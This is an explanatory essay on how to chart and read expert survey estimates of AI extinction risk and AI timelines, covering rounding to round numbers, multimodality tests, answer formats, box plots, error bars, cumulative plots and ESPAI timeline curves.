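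Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, examined how to redistribute the excess 50s to other values. Analysts can also ask respondents what their answers meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. A survey of AI experts could easily add such a question, and its chart could show the "don't know" answers in a different color.

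Another precaution is to define 50% in the instructions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 50% as equally likely to occur or not, and 0% as certain not to occur. This should discourage careless answers, though a respondent with no idea could still think "equally likely" fits.

Zero is also a round number. Seven XPT forecasters gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI by 2100, and Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted ten out of 161 who did the same for extinction from nuclear war.

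One way to tell a heap from a real group is to replace each answer with the range of beliefs it might stand for. Giustinelli and colleagues use each person's other answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then turn each number into an interval. Someone whose answers are all multiples of ten might mean anything from 45% to 55% by "50%", while someone who also says 3% and 47% probably means something closer to 50%. If a peak disappears when the answers are spread over their intervals, it was a heap produced by rounding. This method requires several answers from each person, which many AI risk surveys could provide.

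In the invented panel, the three answers of 50% form the only peak in the upper group. If two of those experts meant "no idea", the rest of the group is spread evenly from 20% to 90%, so the peak is weak evidence of anything. The gap below the group, between 2% and 20%, is harder to explain away. Rounding would not empty it, because people in that range would round to 5%, 10% or 15%, which are all inside the gap. Even without the three answers of 50%, seven experts remain above the gap and ten below it.

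### Tests for more than one mode

Statisticians have tests for whether a set of answers has more modes than chance would explain. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth* describes the general problem as choosing between the hypothesis that the underlying distribution has k modes and the hypothesis that it has more than k. When the question is whether experts fall into groups, k is 1.

The best-known test of whether a distribution has a single mode comes from *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985). It starts with a staircase plot of the share of answers at or below each value. For a distribution with a single mode, a curve of these shares gets steeper up to the mode and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this kind that stays closest to the staircase, and the dip is the largest vertical distance between the two. The p-value is the share of same-sized samples from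 a flat distribution that would have a dip at least as large. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the flat distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-mode distribution that is hardest to tell from one with several modes.

The dip test's main attraction, as *Z-Dip (2025)* points out, is that it needs no bandwidth or other smoothing setting. But a low p-value indicates only that there is more than one mode, since R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* describes the alternative hypothesis as "at least bimodal". The test does not count the groups or show that they are far apart, so it cannot establish that a panel is polarized.

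The invented panel's dip on the percent axis is 0.075, and it comes from repeated answers rather than from the panel's two groups. Three experts said 1% and three said 50%, so the staircase rises by 3/20, or 0.15, at each of those values. A single-mode line can jump only at its mode, so it must pass through at least one of these steps without jumping, and it then misses the top or bottom of that step by at least 0.075. The long gap adds nothing to the dip, because the high answers can be the tail of a distribution with its mode near zero. With twenty answers, the dip would have to be roughly 0.1 to reject a single mode at the usual 5% level. On the logarithmic axis, which leaves out the answer of zero, the dip is about 0.08, which is also too small.

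*Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler) gives two software examples of how the test can mislead. For the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1, the p-value is 0, because samples from a continuous flat distribution would never produce such ties. But the test usually finds nothing significant in 100 values drawn half from one bell curve and half from another, with the centers three standard deviations apart. An analyst might therefore mistake clusters at round numbers for real groups when survey answers are heavily rounded, and could easily miss real groups when the panel is small.

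Silverman's test, the main alternative, finds the critical bandwidth, the smallest amount of smoothing that leaves a density curve with only one peak. If the data have two well-separated groups, merging them takes a lot of smoothing. To judge whether the amount is surprising, the analyst draws many new samples from the curve at that bandwidth and checks how often they need even more smoothing. *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates* suggests that the method might also help choose how much to smooth a density curve.

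On the percent axis, the critical bandwidth for the invented panel is about 17 points, slightly less than the rule of thumb's 18. Heaping affects this test too. Removing two of the three 50s lowers the critical bandwidth to about 12 points, so much of the apparent evidence of a second mode comes from two people who may have meant "no idea".

*Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS (2018)* compared the dip test and Silverman's test on simulated data. When two groups were far apart, both tests detected them easily, and the dip test's p-value was about 0.000002. When the groups were close together, the dip test (p = 0.31) and the original version of Silverman's test missed them, but an adjusted version of Silverman's test came close to the 5% threshold. This suggests that the adjusted test is more sensitive, although one simulated dataset per case is weak evidence.

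The results of both tests, like the number of modes, also depend on the axis. With enough answers drawn from the normal curve that a commenter fitted to the LessWrong poll, the dip test would reject a single mode on the percent axis, but on the log-odds axis it would do so only by chance. On any axis, failing to reject a single mode in a panel of twenty does not show that its members agree.

### Menus and ranges

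Some surveys bin the answers in advance by offering respondents a fixed list of probabilities. A 2021 survey on existential catastrophe from AI offered 33, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, including every whole percentage from 1% to 9%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. A researcher who had run a similar survey with an open question objected that respondents would infer from so many fine gradations at the low end that low answers are normal. The low options also came first, though the researcher doubted that their position mattered much.

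The objection is plausible, but no one compared the menu with an open question, so the size of any effect is unknown. The middle option on the menu was 20%, and someone who picked at random would have chosen an answer below 10% about 42% of the time. The design had a practical reason, since people who think the risk is tiny need some way to say so. But the menu had no 0%, and someone who believed 99% had to choose between 95% and certainty.

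If a chart of these answers gives every option a bar of the same width, it spaces the options evenly regardless of their values. The step from 1% to 2% is then as long as the step from 90% to 95% or from 0.001% to 0.01%. This mixture of a linear percent scale and a logarithmic one has some use, but readers have no reason to expect it.

Other formats force even coarser answers. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, interviewers in India asked people to show how likely an event was by putting up to ten beans on a plate, which made the task easier but allowed only multiples of 10%. The problem was subtler in the 2022 edition of ESPAI, which asked researchers to divide 100% among several possible outcomes. Anyone who gave an extremely bad outcome one chance in a million had to enter 0.0001% and adjust another answer to something like 49.9999%, and many would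 probably just type 0% instead.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked respondents to choose a probability range. Its authors, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 and matched the answers of 89 people who replied both before and after it. The options for the probability of an AI catastrophe were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. ESPAI had asked almost the same question but let respondents enter their own number.

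Respondents can pick a range quickly, and ranges would still show the invented panel's two groups, with ten experts under 5% and none clearly inside the next range. But 0.001% and 4% both fall under the label "very unlikely or impossible", and no choice of chart axis can recover the difference. Someone whose estimate is exactly 20% must also choose between two ranges that both include it.

Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so they report that the median rose from 50% to 70% after the talk, but the survey only shows that it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A person who went from 59% to 61% and one who went from 41% to 79% would both count as moving by 20 points. The means, 50.5% before and 56.9% after, are also imprecise, since a real answer could be up to ten points from its midpoint. The direction of change is more reliable. Of the 35 people who changed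 their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The paper's first chart draws kernel density curves from these midpoints for groups of 10, 15, 31 and 32 people. The smooth curves make it look as if people could answer anywhere on the scale, but they could choose only seven values. The three middle midpoints are 20 points apart, so a bandwidth well under ten points would create a separate bump at each one, even if the audience's views were spread evenly. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, so the entire difference between that group's two curves comes from those two people.

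A histogram with the survey's own ranges as its bins would show the answers more accurately, if the bar heights were adjusted for the widths of the ranges. Suppose 10% of respondents answered "above 95%" and 20% answered "40–60%". The middle range has twice as many people, but the end range is only a quarter as wide, so the end range's bar should be twice as high. Equal-width bars showing only the number of people would hide this peak near certainty.

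### Percentages or "1 in X"

The units in a question can matter more than all the chart designer's choices. As part of the XPT project, 912 US college graduates answered in percentages, and their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers listed some low-probability events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, the latter 600,000 times smaller than before.

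The second median would look like zero on a percent axis, but on a logarithmic axis it would be almost six powers of ten to the left of the first. A reader who saw the two charts without the questions would think they came from different populations.

The experiment introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so it doesn't show which had the larger effect. The examples included a coin toss, at 1 in 2, but also the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. People may have placed extinction among the rare events on the list. Percentages may instead lead to higher estimates, because people usually see them in contexts such as elections, where the chances are neither very low nor very high. One online commenter suggested testing the same examples with percentages, and more common events with the "1 in X" format, which would separate the two effects.

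*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)* warns that people comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may think the larger number means the larger chance. If some respondents made that mistake when filling in the X in "1 in X", they would have reported a lower risk than they meant. But percentages below 1% are also awkward because they need decimals, so neither set of answers is clearly the public's true opinion.

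It is unclear whether experts are as easily swayed. A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement of the XPT results, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for the experts, most of whom had already thought about these risks, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the estimates enormously. The tournament's experts had also seen a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

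*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) acknowledged that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test other ways of asking, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. Until such tests show how much the question format affects experts' answers, a chart that spreads those answers over many factors of ten should print the exact question beside the axis, along with any examples or earlier estimates that respondents saw.

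## Medians, error bars and box plots

Many charts leave out the individual answers and show only a few summary values, such as a median, a mean or a range. This saves space, but panels with very different answers can produce the same summary values.

A box plot combines several of them. Its box runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, with a line at the median, and lines called whiskers extend from both ends. In the usual version, named after the statistician John Tukey, each whisker ends at the farthest answer within one and a half box lengths of the box. Any answer farther out gets its own dot. On a percent axis, the box for the twenty invented answers runs from 0.3% to 50%, the median line is at 11%, and the whiskers end at 0% and 90%.

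### Two panels with the same box plot

Suppose that a second panel of twenty experts gives these answers, in percent:

0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 3, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 25, 35, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90

Six of these experts answered between 2% and 20%, where nobody on the first panel did. Yet the two box plots are identical, including the whiskers.

This can happen because a box plot marks only the boundaries between quarters of the panel. Each quarter here has five people, and most of their answers could vary between the boundaries without changing the plot. In the first panel, the five answers just below the median line are 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 2%, all far from the line. In the second panel, they are 0.5%, 3%, 6%, 8% and 10%, the highest of which is close to it.

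In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) automated the search for different datasets with the same summary statistics. Their program nudges data points at random, keeps a change only if the chosen statistics stay the same to two decimal places, and favors changes that bring the data closer to a target shape. Starting from a bell-shaped distribution, they produced five others, including some with the data pushed toward the edges. All six have the same box plot. These examples prove that a box plot cannot rule out separate groups, but they don't show how often real panels contain such groups.

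A box plot can hide a large group more easily than a small one. Suppose that 16 of 20 experts answer between 1% and 4% and the other four answer 80%. The box covers only the low answers, and the four at 80% appear as outliers, drawn as a single dot because their answers are identical. If six experts answer 80% instead, the top of the box moves up to 80% and the dot disappears, so the chart no longer shows them as a separate group.

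### When the median jumps and when it stays still

Losing one expert can move the first panel's median as far as gaining one. Removing the expert who answered 20% lowers it to 2%, and removing the expert who answered 2% raises it to 20%. The same removals would move the mean, usually considered less stable, only from 27.3% to 27.7% or 28.6%. In the second panel, removing either of the two middle experts moves the median by one point, to 10% or 12%. The box plots do not show that the first panel's median is more sensitive to losing an expert.

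Something similar happened in the 2023 ESPAI survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The survey gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of the extinction question. One was the question about future AI advances described earlier, and another asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% for the first version and 51% for the second, while the medians were 5% and 10%.

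A difference of four points in that share, small enough to be chance, thus went with a doubling of the median. At least half of the first group said 5% or less and 47% said 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer in between. People who round to 5% or 10% leave a small gap there, and the median jumps across it. (The paper describes the shares both as "at least" and as "greater than" 10%, but if 51% had answered more than 10%, the second median would have to be above 10%.)

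A chart that shows only medians can also hide a change in opinion. Another ESPAI question asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. But the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

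### Confidence intervals and the spread of answers

An error bar around a mean can represent two very different things: how precisely the survey measured the mean, or how far apart the answers are. A 95% confidence interval represents precision. If researchers repeated a survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the mean of the whole population. The usual formula is

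mean ± 1.96 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people. The quantity s/√n is called the standard error.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes the 1,321 answers to the first version of ESPAI's extinction question. The answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The standard error is therefore about 0.63 points, and the confidence interval for the mean runs from about 15.0% to 17.4%. The middle 90% of the answers run from 0% to 70%, a range about 28 times as wide as the confidence interval.

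A bigger survey narrows the first range, the confidence interval, and leaves the second about the same. For the invented panel, the confidence interval runs from 12.7% to 41.9%, using the slightly larger multiplier that small samples require, and three of the twenty experts gave answers inside it. If the panel had 2,000 experts who answered in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 26.0% and 28.6%, and none of their answers would be inside it.

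Grace and colleagues charted their mean extinction estimates with error bars extending one standard error on each side. For the question Kauk reanalyzed, the whole bar covers about 1.3 percentage points. Only 149 people had answered the same question in 2022, so the bar for that year would be three times as long even if the researchers disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues warn about this effect of sample size in the caption of another chart, which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, but not on the extinction chart itself.

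Confidence intervals for medians can be misread in the same way. To calculate one by bootstrapping, a computer draws many samples of the original size from the survey's answers, allowing repeats, and records the median of each. For the XPT's question about extinction from AI by 2100, the interval was 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. The superforecasters' interval spans less than one order of magnitude, while their individual answers above zero spanned about eleven orders of magnitude.

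Bootstrapping the invented panel would give a median of 2% or less in about 41% of samples and 10% or more in the rest. A 95% interval drawn as a solid bar would also be misleading, because it would cover the values between 2% and 10%, where no sample's median could fall.

Longer error bars based on the standard deviation do not solve the problem either. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations covers about 95% of the values in data that follow a bell curve, but for the ESPAI answers that range would run from −29% to 61%. A probability cannot be negative, and the range leaves out many of the most worried researchers. Percentiles are better for skewed probabilities because they always fall between the lowest and highest answers.

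### Researchers and language models in one chart

Kauk's chart is a good test of summary marks because it includes both kinds of interval. It compares the ESPAI researchers with 241 large language models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model the same question, word for word, and averaged its answers over five runs.

The chart has one box for the researchers and separate boxes for models from the United States, China and other regions. Each box covers the middle half of the answers, with a line at the median, and its whiskers cover the middle 90%. A diamond marks the mean, and a bar shows its 95% confidence interval. The axis is logarithmic, and all values of 0.1% or less, including 0%, appear at the bottom.

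This design makes it hard to mistake a precise mean for agreement. On a 100-millimeter axis from 0.1% to 100%, the researchers' confidence interval takes up about 2 millimeters, while their box and whiskers take up about 95. The middle 90% of all the models' answers, from 3.5% to 15.8%, would take up about 22 millimeters.

The chart also shows that which group appears more worried depends on whether medians or means are compared, which a chart with only one of them would hide. The models' median is 10.0%, twice the researchers' 5%, but the researchers' mean is 16.2%, well above the models' 10.2%.

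The box plot hides the shape of the researchers' answers. Their box could contain one broad cluster or several narrow ones, and it does not show how few people answered between 5% and 10%. Since the lower whisker ends at 0%, at least about 66 researchers must have answered zero or something that rounds to it. The chart puts them in the same place as anyone who said 0.1%, whereas a separate column for zeros would have kept them apart. About as many researchers gave answers above the upper whisker, but the chart does not mark them, so readers cannot tell an answer of 75% from one of 100%.

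The comparison of spread is also uneven, because each researcher answered once, while each model's value is an average of five answers. By Kauk's estimate of reliability, nearly half of the variation in single answers came from differences between runs, and averaging removed most of that. Without the averaging, the models' standard deviation might have been about 6 points instead of the reported 4.6. That is still only about a quarter of the researchers' 23, so the conclusion that the models agree more closely still holds.

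The models' confidence intervals are less trustworthy. The formula gives a range of 9.6% to 10.8% for all 241 models, but it assumes that their answers are independent. Many of the models come from the same developers and probably learned from much of the same text. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or other human sources. Kauk warns that the models' answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

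The boxes don't show how uncertain each respondent was. Kauk asked each model for a 90% interval around its estimate, and newer models gave higher upper limits than older ones. But the newer models' estimates were closer together, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5 for the older models. A reader who took a small box as a sign of confidence would conclude that the newer models were more certain, but their intervals suggest the opposite. ESPAI did not ask researchers for such intervals, so no chart could compare their uncertainty with the models'.

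### How people misread error bars

Readers often have to guess what an error bar means. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) found 46 papers with charts of averages among those accepted at a visualization conference from 2010 to 2013. In 22 of them, the error bars had no label. In the others, the bars represented anything from a standard error to the full range of the data. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, one student thought an error bar ran from the lowest data point to the highest, and another thought the same kind of bar indicated statistical significance.

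The choice of interval affects what people believe even when the chart labels it clearly. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, invented a game in which two players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one, but slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

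In the first experiment, 2,351 online workers saw either 95% confidence intervals for the two averages or 95% prediction intervals, which cover about 95% of individual slides. The analysis included the 1,743 who passed an attention check. When the caption described only the interval in the chart, people who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay an average of 80 Ice Dollars for the special boulder and thought it would win 86% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals were willing to pay 50 and estimated 67%. Someone who cared only about the expected winnings would have paid at most 17.5. When the caption described both intervals, the average offers were closer, at 72 with confidence intervals and 54 with prediction intervals.

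In a second experiment, another 2,400 workers distributed 100 balls among 20 bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. The true standard deviation was 15.3 meters. People who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with an average standard deviation of about 11 meters, compared with about 17.5 for those who had seen prediction intervals. Drawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis of the prediction-interval chart made people offer less for the boulder, but they still underestimated the variation.

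This suggests that readers of an expert survey with a narrow confidence interval will think the experts agree more than they do. The effect was smaller than it would have been if participants had thought the confidence interval covered 95% of the slides, which would imply a standard deviation of only about half a meter. The participants were members of the public, and the slides followed a bell curve, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice two groups.

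Hofman and colleagues thought printing a second chart for every result would burden readers. They also warned that drawing both intervals on one axis could make small differences between means hard to read. Kauk's chart has this drawback, but for a panel of experts, hiding the spread would be a bigger problem.

### How people misread bars of averages

Drawing the mean as the top of a solid bar adds another source of error. Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, found that people think a value inside the bar is more likely to belong to the data than a value above the bar at the same distance from the top. This "within-the-bar bias" appeared with and without error bars.

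Correll and Gleicher tested whether other designs would prevent this bias. They showed 96 people a series of 36 charts, each with an average, a margin of error and a red dot for a possible outcome. With bar charts, people rated dots below the average as more likely than dots the same distance above it. The difference was not significant with box plots, violin plots or gradient plots, which fade with distance from the average. These designs are symmetrical around the average, so neither side looks as if it contains the data.

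In another experiment, 48 people saw bar charts with the possible outcome written below as text. The bias persisted when the margin of error was shown in the chart. Moving the margin into the text as well removed the bias, but people were also more confident and made the expected prediction in only 62% of trials, compared with 92% when the error bars were visible. In a third experiment, 96 people compared two averages, and those who saw bar charts predicted larger differences than those who saw the other designs.

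These results do not show that ordinary box plots work well for divided estimates, because Correll and Gleicher changed the box and whiskers to represent confidence intervals for the mean. Their violin plots had a similar meaning. They also note that data with one peak and data with two can have identical box plots.

Later experiments asked people to draw the data they imagined behind a bar. In *The Uniformity Fallacy* (2025), Wilmer and Kerns cite their 2021 finding that one person in five put most or all of the data inside the bar, as if its top were a limit instead of an average. In the newer experiment, 134 people from an international online sample copied four textbook charts and drew 20 dots for each bar, and 27% of the 520 usable drawings showed the same error. A reader who made this error with an ESPAI bar ending at 16.2% would think that hardly any researcher gave a higher answer.

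Wilmer and Kerns also classified 35% of the drawings as having no tails, meaning that extreme values were as common as middle ones. At least one of the two errors appeared in 51% of the drawings. But the no-tails classification treats a bell curve as the right answer, so a drawing with two separate clusters would also count as an error. That makes sense for the textbook data, but such a drawing could be the most accurate for a divided panel of experts.

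People can misread a bar even when told what its top means. In *The Paradox of Certainty*, Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2025) asked 221 students to mark the average fitness scores of two groups. The instructions explained that the top of each bar was the average, yet about a third of the students marked other places, often the middle of the bar. Their average error was smaller when they estimated the mean from a cloud of individual scores. With lopsided data, however, their estimates were closer to the median than to the mean. Readers of a chart of individual AI risk estimates might also guess closer to the median and so underestimate the mean.

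### What box plots do well

The main advantage of box plots is that many fit on a page. ESPAI has about 250 estimates of when AI will be able to do each of 39 tasks. Histograms of all 39 would be hard to compare, but box plots could be stacked on a shared axis and sorted by median, so a reader could quickly find the tasks with the latest dates and those with the most disagreement.

A box plot also shows much more than an average. Of the two earlier panels of ten with the same mean and median, the one split between 0% and 100% would have a box stretching across the whole axis, and the unanimous one would have a box that shrinks to a line. A very long box with short whiskers is weak evidence that a panel may be divided, because the invented panel's box covers 55% of the distance between its whisker ends, and an evenly spread panel's box would cover about 50%.

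Unlike the geometric mean, the box hardly changes if one answer is extremely low. Changing the axis also affects the box less than it affects a density curve, except when a percentile falls between two distant answers, as the invented panel's median does.

Tukey's whiskers depend on the axis. Suppose a panel's box runs from 1% to 10%. On a percent axis, the box is nine points long, so anyone who answers above 23.5% is an outlier. If the software applies the same rule to the logarithms, nobody above the box can be an outlier, but anyone below about 0.03% is one. Switching to logarithms therefore makes the most skeptical experts look like the exceptions instead of the most worried ones.

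Whiskers at fixed percentiles, like Kauk's, avoid this if the chart states which percentiles they mark. For a survey with dozens of questions, these box plots can show which questions divide the experts most. The few questions that matter most to readers should also have charts of all the answers, even where the boxes are small, because a group that gave fewer than a quarter of the answers may lie entirely outside the box.

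## Cumulative distribution plots

In a cumulative distribution plot, the height of the curve at any probability is the share of respondents whose estimates are at or below that probability. The curve includes every answer, so it is flat between 2% and 20%, where none of the twenty invented answers fall. A box plot of the same answers has no mark for this gap.

### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw the curve, one sorts the answers and moves from left to right, going up one step for each answer. With n respondents, the height at x is

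F(x) = (number of answers at or below x)/n

In the invented panel, each expert adds 5 percentage points to the curve's height. The curve starts at 5% because one expert answered 0%, and it rises to 30% at an answer of 0.5%. Three experts answered 1%, so the curve jumps 15 points there, and it reaches 50% at 2%. It stays flat until 20%, then rises again to reach 100% at the highest answer, 90%.

The level stretch shows the division in the panel. Its length is the distance between the two groups, and its height is the share of experts in the lower one. The curve also shows small groups. In the earlier panel where 16 experts answered between 1% and 4% and four answered 80%, the box plot reduced the four to a single dot. The cumulative curve for that panel has a long level stretch between estimates of 4% and 80%, at a height of 80% because 16 of the 20 experts are in the lower group. Cumulative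 curves also distinguish the two panels that had identical box plots. Between estimates of 2% and 20%, the first panel's curve stays at 50%, while the second's climbs from 30% to 60%.

A cumulative plot can be read from either axis. The curve's height at 10% on the horizontal axis is the share of experts who answered 10% or less, which is 50%. The curve reaches 75% on the vertical axis at an estimate of 50%, which is the 75th percentile. Subtracting the heights at two estimates gives the share of experts in between. For example, 30% of the panel answered above 20% but no higher than 60%. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2018) recommends the same curve for reporting errors in chemical calculations. A chemist can use it to look up how often a method misses by more than a chosen amount, which can't be worked out from the average error.

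When the answers are probabilities, both axes are in percent, which can confuse readers. The vertical axis shows a share of people, so "share of experts" is a safer label than "cumulative probability". Designers should also draw the curve as steps. Software that joins the points with sloping lines would make the curve rise from 50% to 55% of experts between the answers 2% and 20%, as if someone had given an answer in between.

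A level stretch in the curve doesn't always separate two camps. For the ESPAI question about extinction from future AI advances, the curve would be almost level between 5% and 10% because few people choose 6%, 7% or 8%.

The height of a level stretch is also uncertain in a small sample. If the twenty experts were a random sample of a large field, the share of the field at or below 2% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

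A gap with a few people in it is harder to see, because the curve slopes gently there instead of running level, and a reader has to notice that it is less steep than on either side. A histogram with well-chosen bins shows this kind of gap more clearly.

### What happens when the axis changes

Plotting a cumulative curve doesn't require choosing bins or a bandwidth, so two analysts who plot the same estimates on the same axis will get the same picture. In histograms of the invented panel on a logarithmic axis, the number of peaks ranged from one to five depending on the bins.

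Switching the horizontal axis from a percent scale to a logarithmic one moves the points sideways but does not change their heights. The ten low answers form a nearly vertical line on the percent scale and a long, gradual rise on the logarithmic one. The flat stretch after them stays at 50% on both.

The curve's height also shows how many experts fall below the two extra gaps that the logarithmic axis opens among the lowest answers. The curve crosses these gaps at heights of 10% and 15%, so only two or three very skeptical experts fall below them, while the gap at a height of 50% divides the panel in half.

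The steepness of the curve depends on the scale of the axis. A mode is a place where the curve is steeper than on either side, so the number of modes can change with the scale, and readers cannot determine from a cumulative plot how many modes a panel's estimates have.

Answers of zero are easier to show in a cumulative plot than in a density curve, because the chartmaker doesn't have to replace them with a small positive value to use a logarithmic axis. For the invented panel, the curve starts at a height of 5% at the left edge, which is the share of experts who said 0%. A label there should explain the starting height, since it could also include people whose answers were above zero but too small for the axis.

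### Probability by year

AI surveys often contain another cumulative chart that looks similar but means something different. It plots the probability that AI will have reached some milestone by each calendar year, with years on the horizontal axis. One person's answers can produce a whole curve, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, whereas each person contributes only one step to a cumulative plot of respondents. A steep curve means the person is fairly sure of the date.

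Survey authors usually combine the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. If the average curve passes through 50% in 2047, the mean probability of reaching the milestone by that year is 50%, which does not mean that half of the respondents expect it by then.

The average curve also doesn't show whether experts disagree or share the same uncertainty. Suppose five of ten experts are sure that a milestone will arrive in 2035 and the other five are sure that it will arrive in 2095. The average curve is 0% before 2035, 50% from then until 2095, and 100% afterward. If all ten experts instead thought 2035 and 2095 were equally likely and ruled out every other year, the average curve would be identical.

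Likewise, an average curve of any shape could come from a panel whose members all hold that curve, or from one where each member is certain of a different year and the years are spread out to match. A level stretch in an average timeline is therefore ambiguous, but in a cumulative plot of respondents it always means that no respondent gave an answer in that range.

Real panels have both kinds of variation. In LEAP, a repeated survey of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each account for roughly half of the total variation. An average curve would not show that split.

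Timeline curves do not have to reach 100% either, since a person may think a milestone will never happen. In a LEAP question reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year they expected this if it happened. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers, and meant 2050 as the halfway point, would have a curve that passes through 40% in 2050 and reaches only 80% in 2100.

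### How ESPAI drew its timelines

ESPAI's best-known charts are timelines of this kind. The survey asked each respondent for three points on a curve. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities version), and half gave the probability of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (the fixed-years version). The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points using the gamma distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail toward later years. The fitted cumulative curve always approaches 100%, so this method treats every respondent as sure that the milestone will eventually come.

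*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, plotted the average of the fitted curves with a shaded band showing the 95% bootstrap confidence interval for that average. Thin lines behind both represented a few dozen randomly chosen individuals.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) also fitted gamma curves and shaded 95% confidence intervals around its aggregate forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that its aggregate forecast for human-level machine intelligence varied somewhat with the method used to combine its fitted curves. One method put the 50% point at 2060.

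Grace and colleagues kept the three layers for the 2023 survey and added the 2022 averages. They asked about human-level performance in two ways, first as when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and then as when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey, and in 2116 for occupations, down from 2164. These forecasts predate much of AI's recent progress, so they are now more useful as an example of charting than as a guide to dates.

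The bootstrap band shows only the precision of the average, so it is narrow in a survey this large, however much the researchers disagree. Probabilities cannot have a standard deviation above 50 percentage points, so the band can be at most about five points high for tasks, with 1,714 respondents, and about seven for occupations, with 774.

That leaves the thin lines to show disagreement. When AI Impacts announced the results, it noted that individuals "disagreed a lot" and directed readers to these lines. They show that some people expect the milestone very soon and others expect it centuries from now. But it is hard to estimate from crossing curves what share of respondents holds each view, and a random selection can miss a small group. With thirty lines, a group that makes up 5% of respondents has about a one-in-five chance of not appearing.

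Showing individual forecasts rather than a summary can affect what readers conclude. In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff tested this with ten forecasts of COVID-19 cases and a summary based on their medians. People who saw only the individual forecasts responded differently from people who saw only the summary, apparently because of the outliers. People who saw both responded similarly regardless of which came first. If outliers matter this much, readers' impressions of an ESPAI chart may depend partly on which lines were randomly selected.

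The researchers may not have realized how far apart their estimates were. ESPAI asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much". Yet among people asked for the probability that machines would be able to do this within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and at least 15% said 75% or more.

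### Shading the middle half

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and proposed a different chart. He dropped the bootstrap band and the random lines and instead shaded the middle half of respondents' probabilities for each year, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, like the box in a box plot.

In his main chart, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, the median probability is 20% for 2048, with shading from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the median is 80%, with shading from 25% to 100%. Of his four changes, he was most confident that this one was an improvement.

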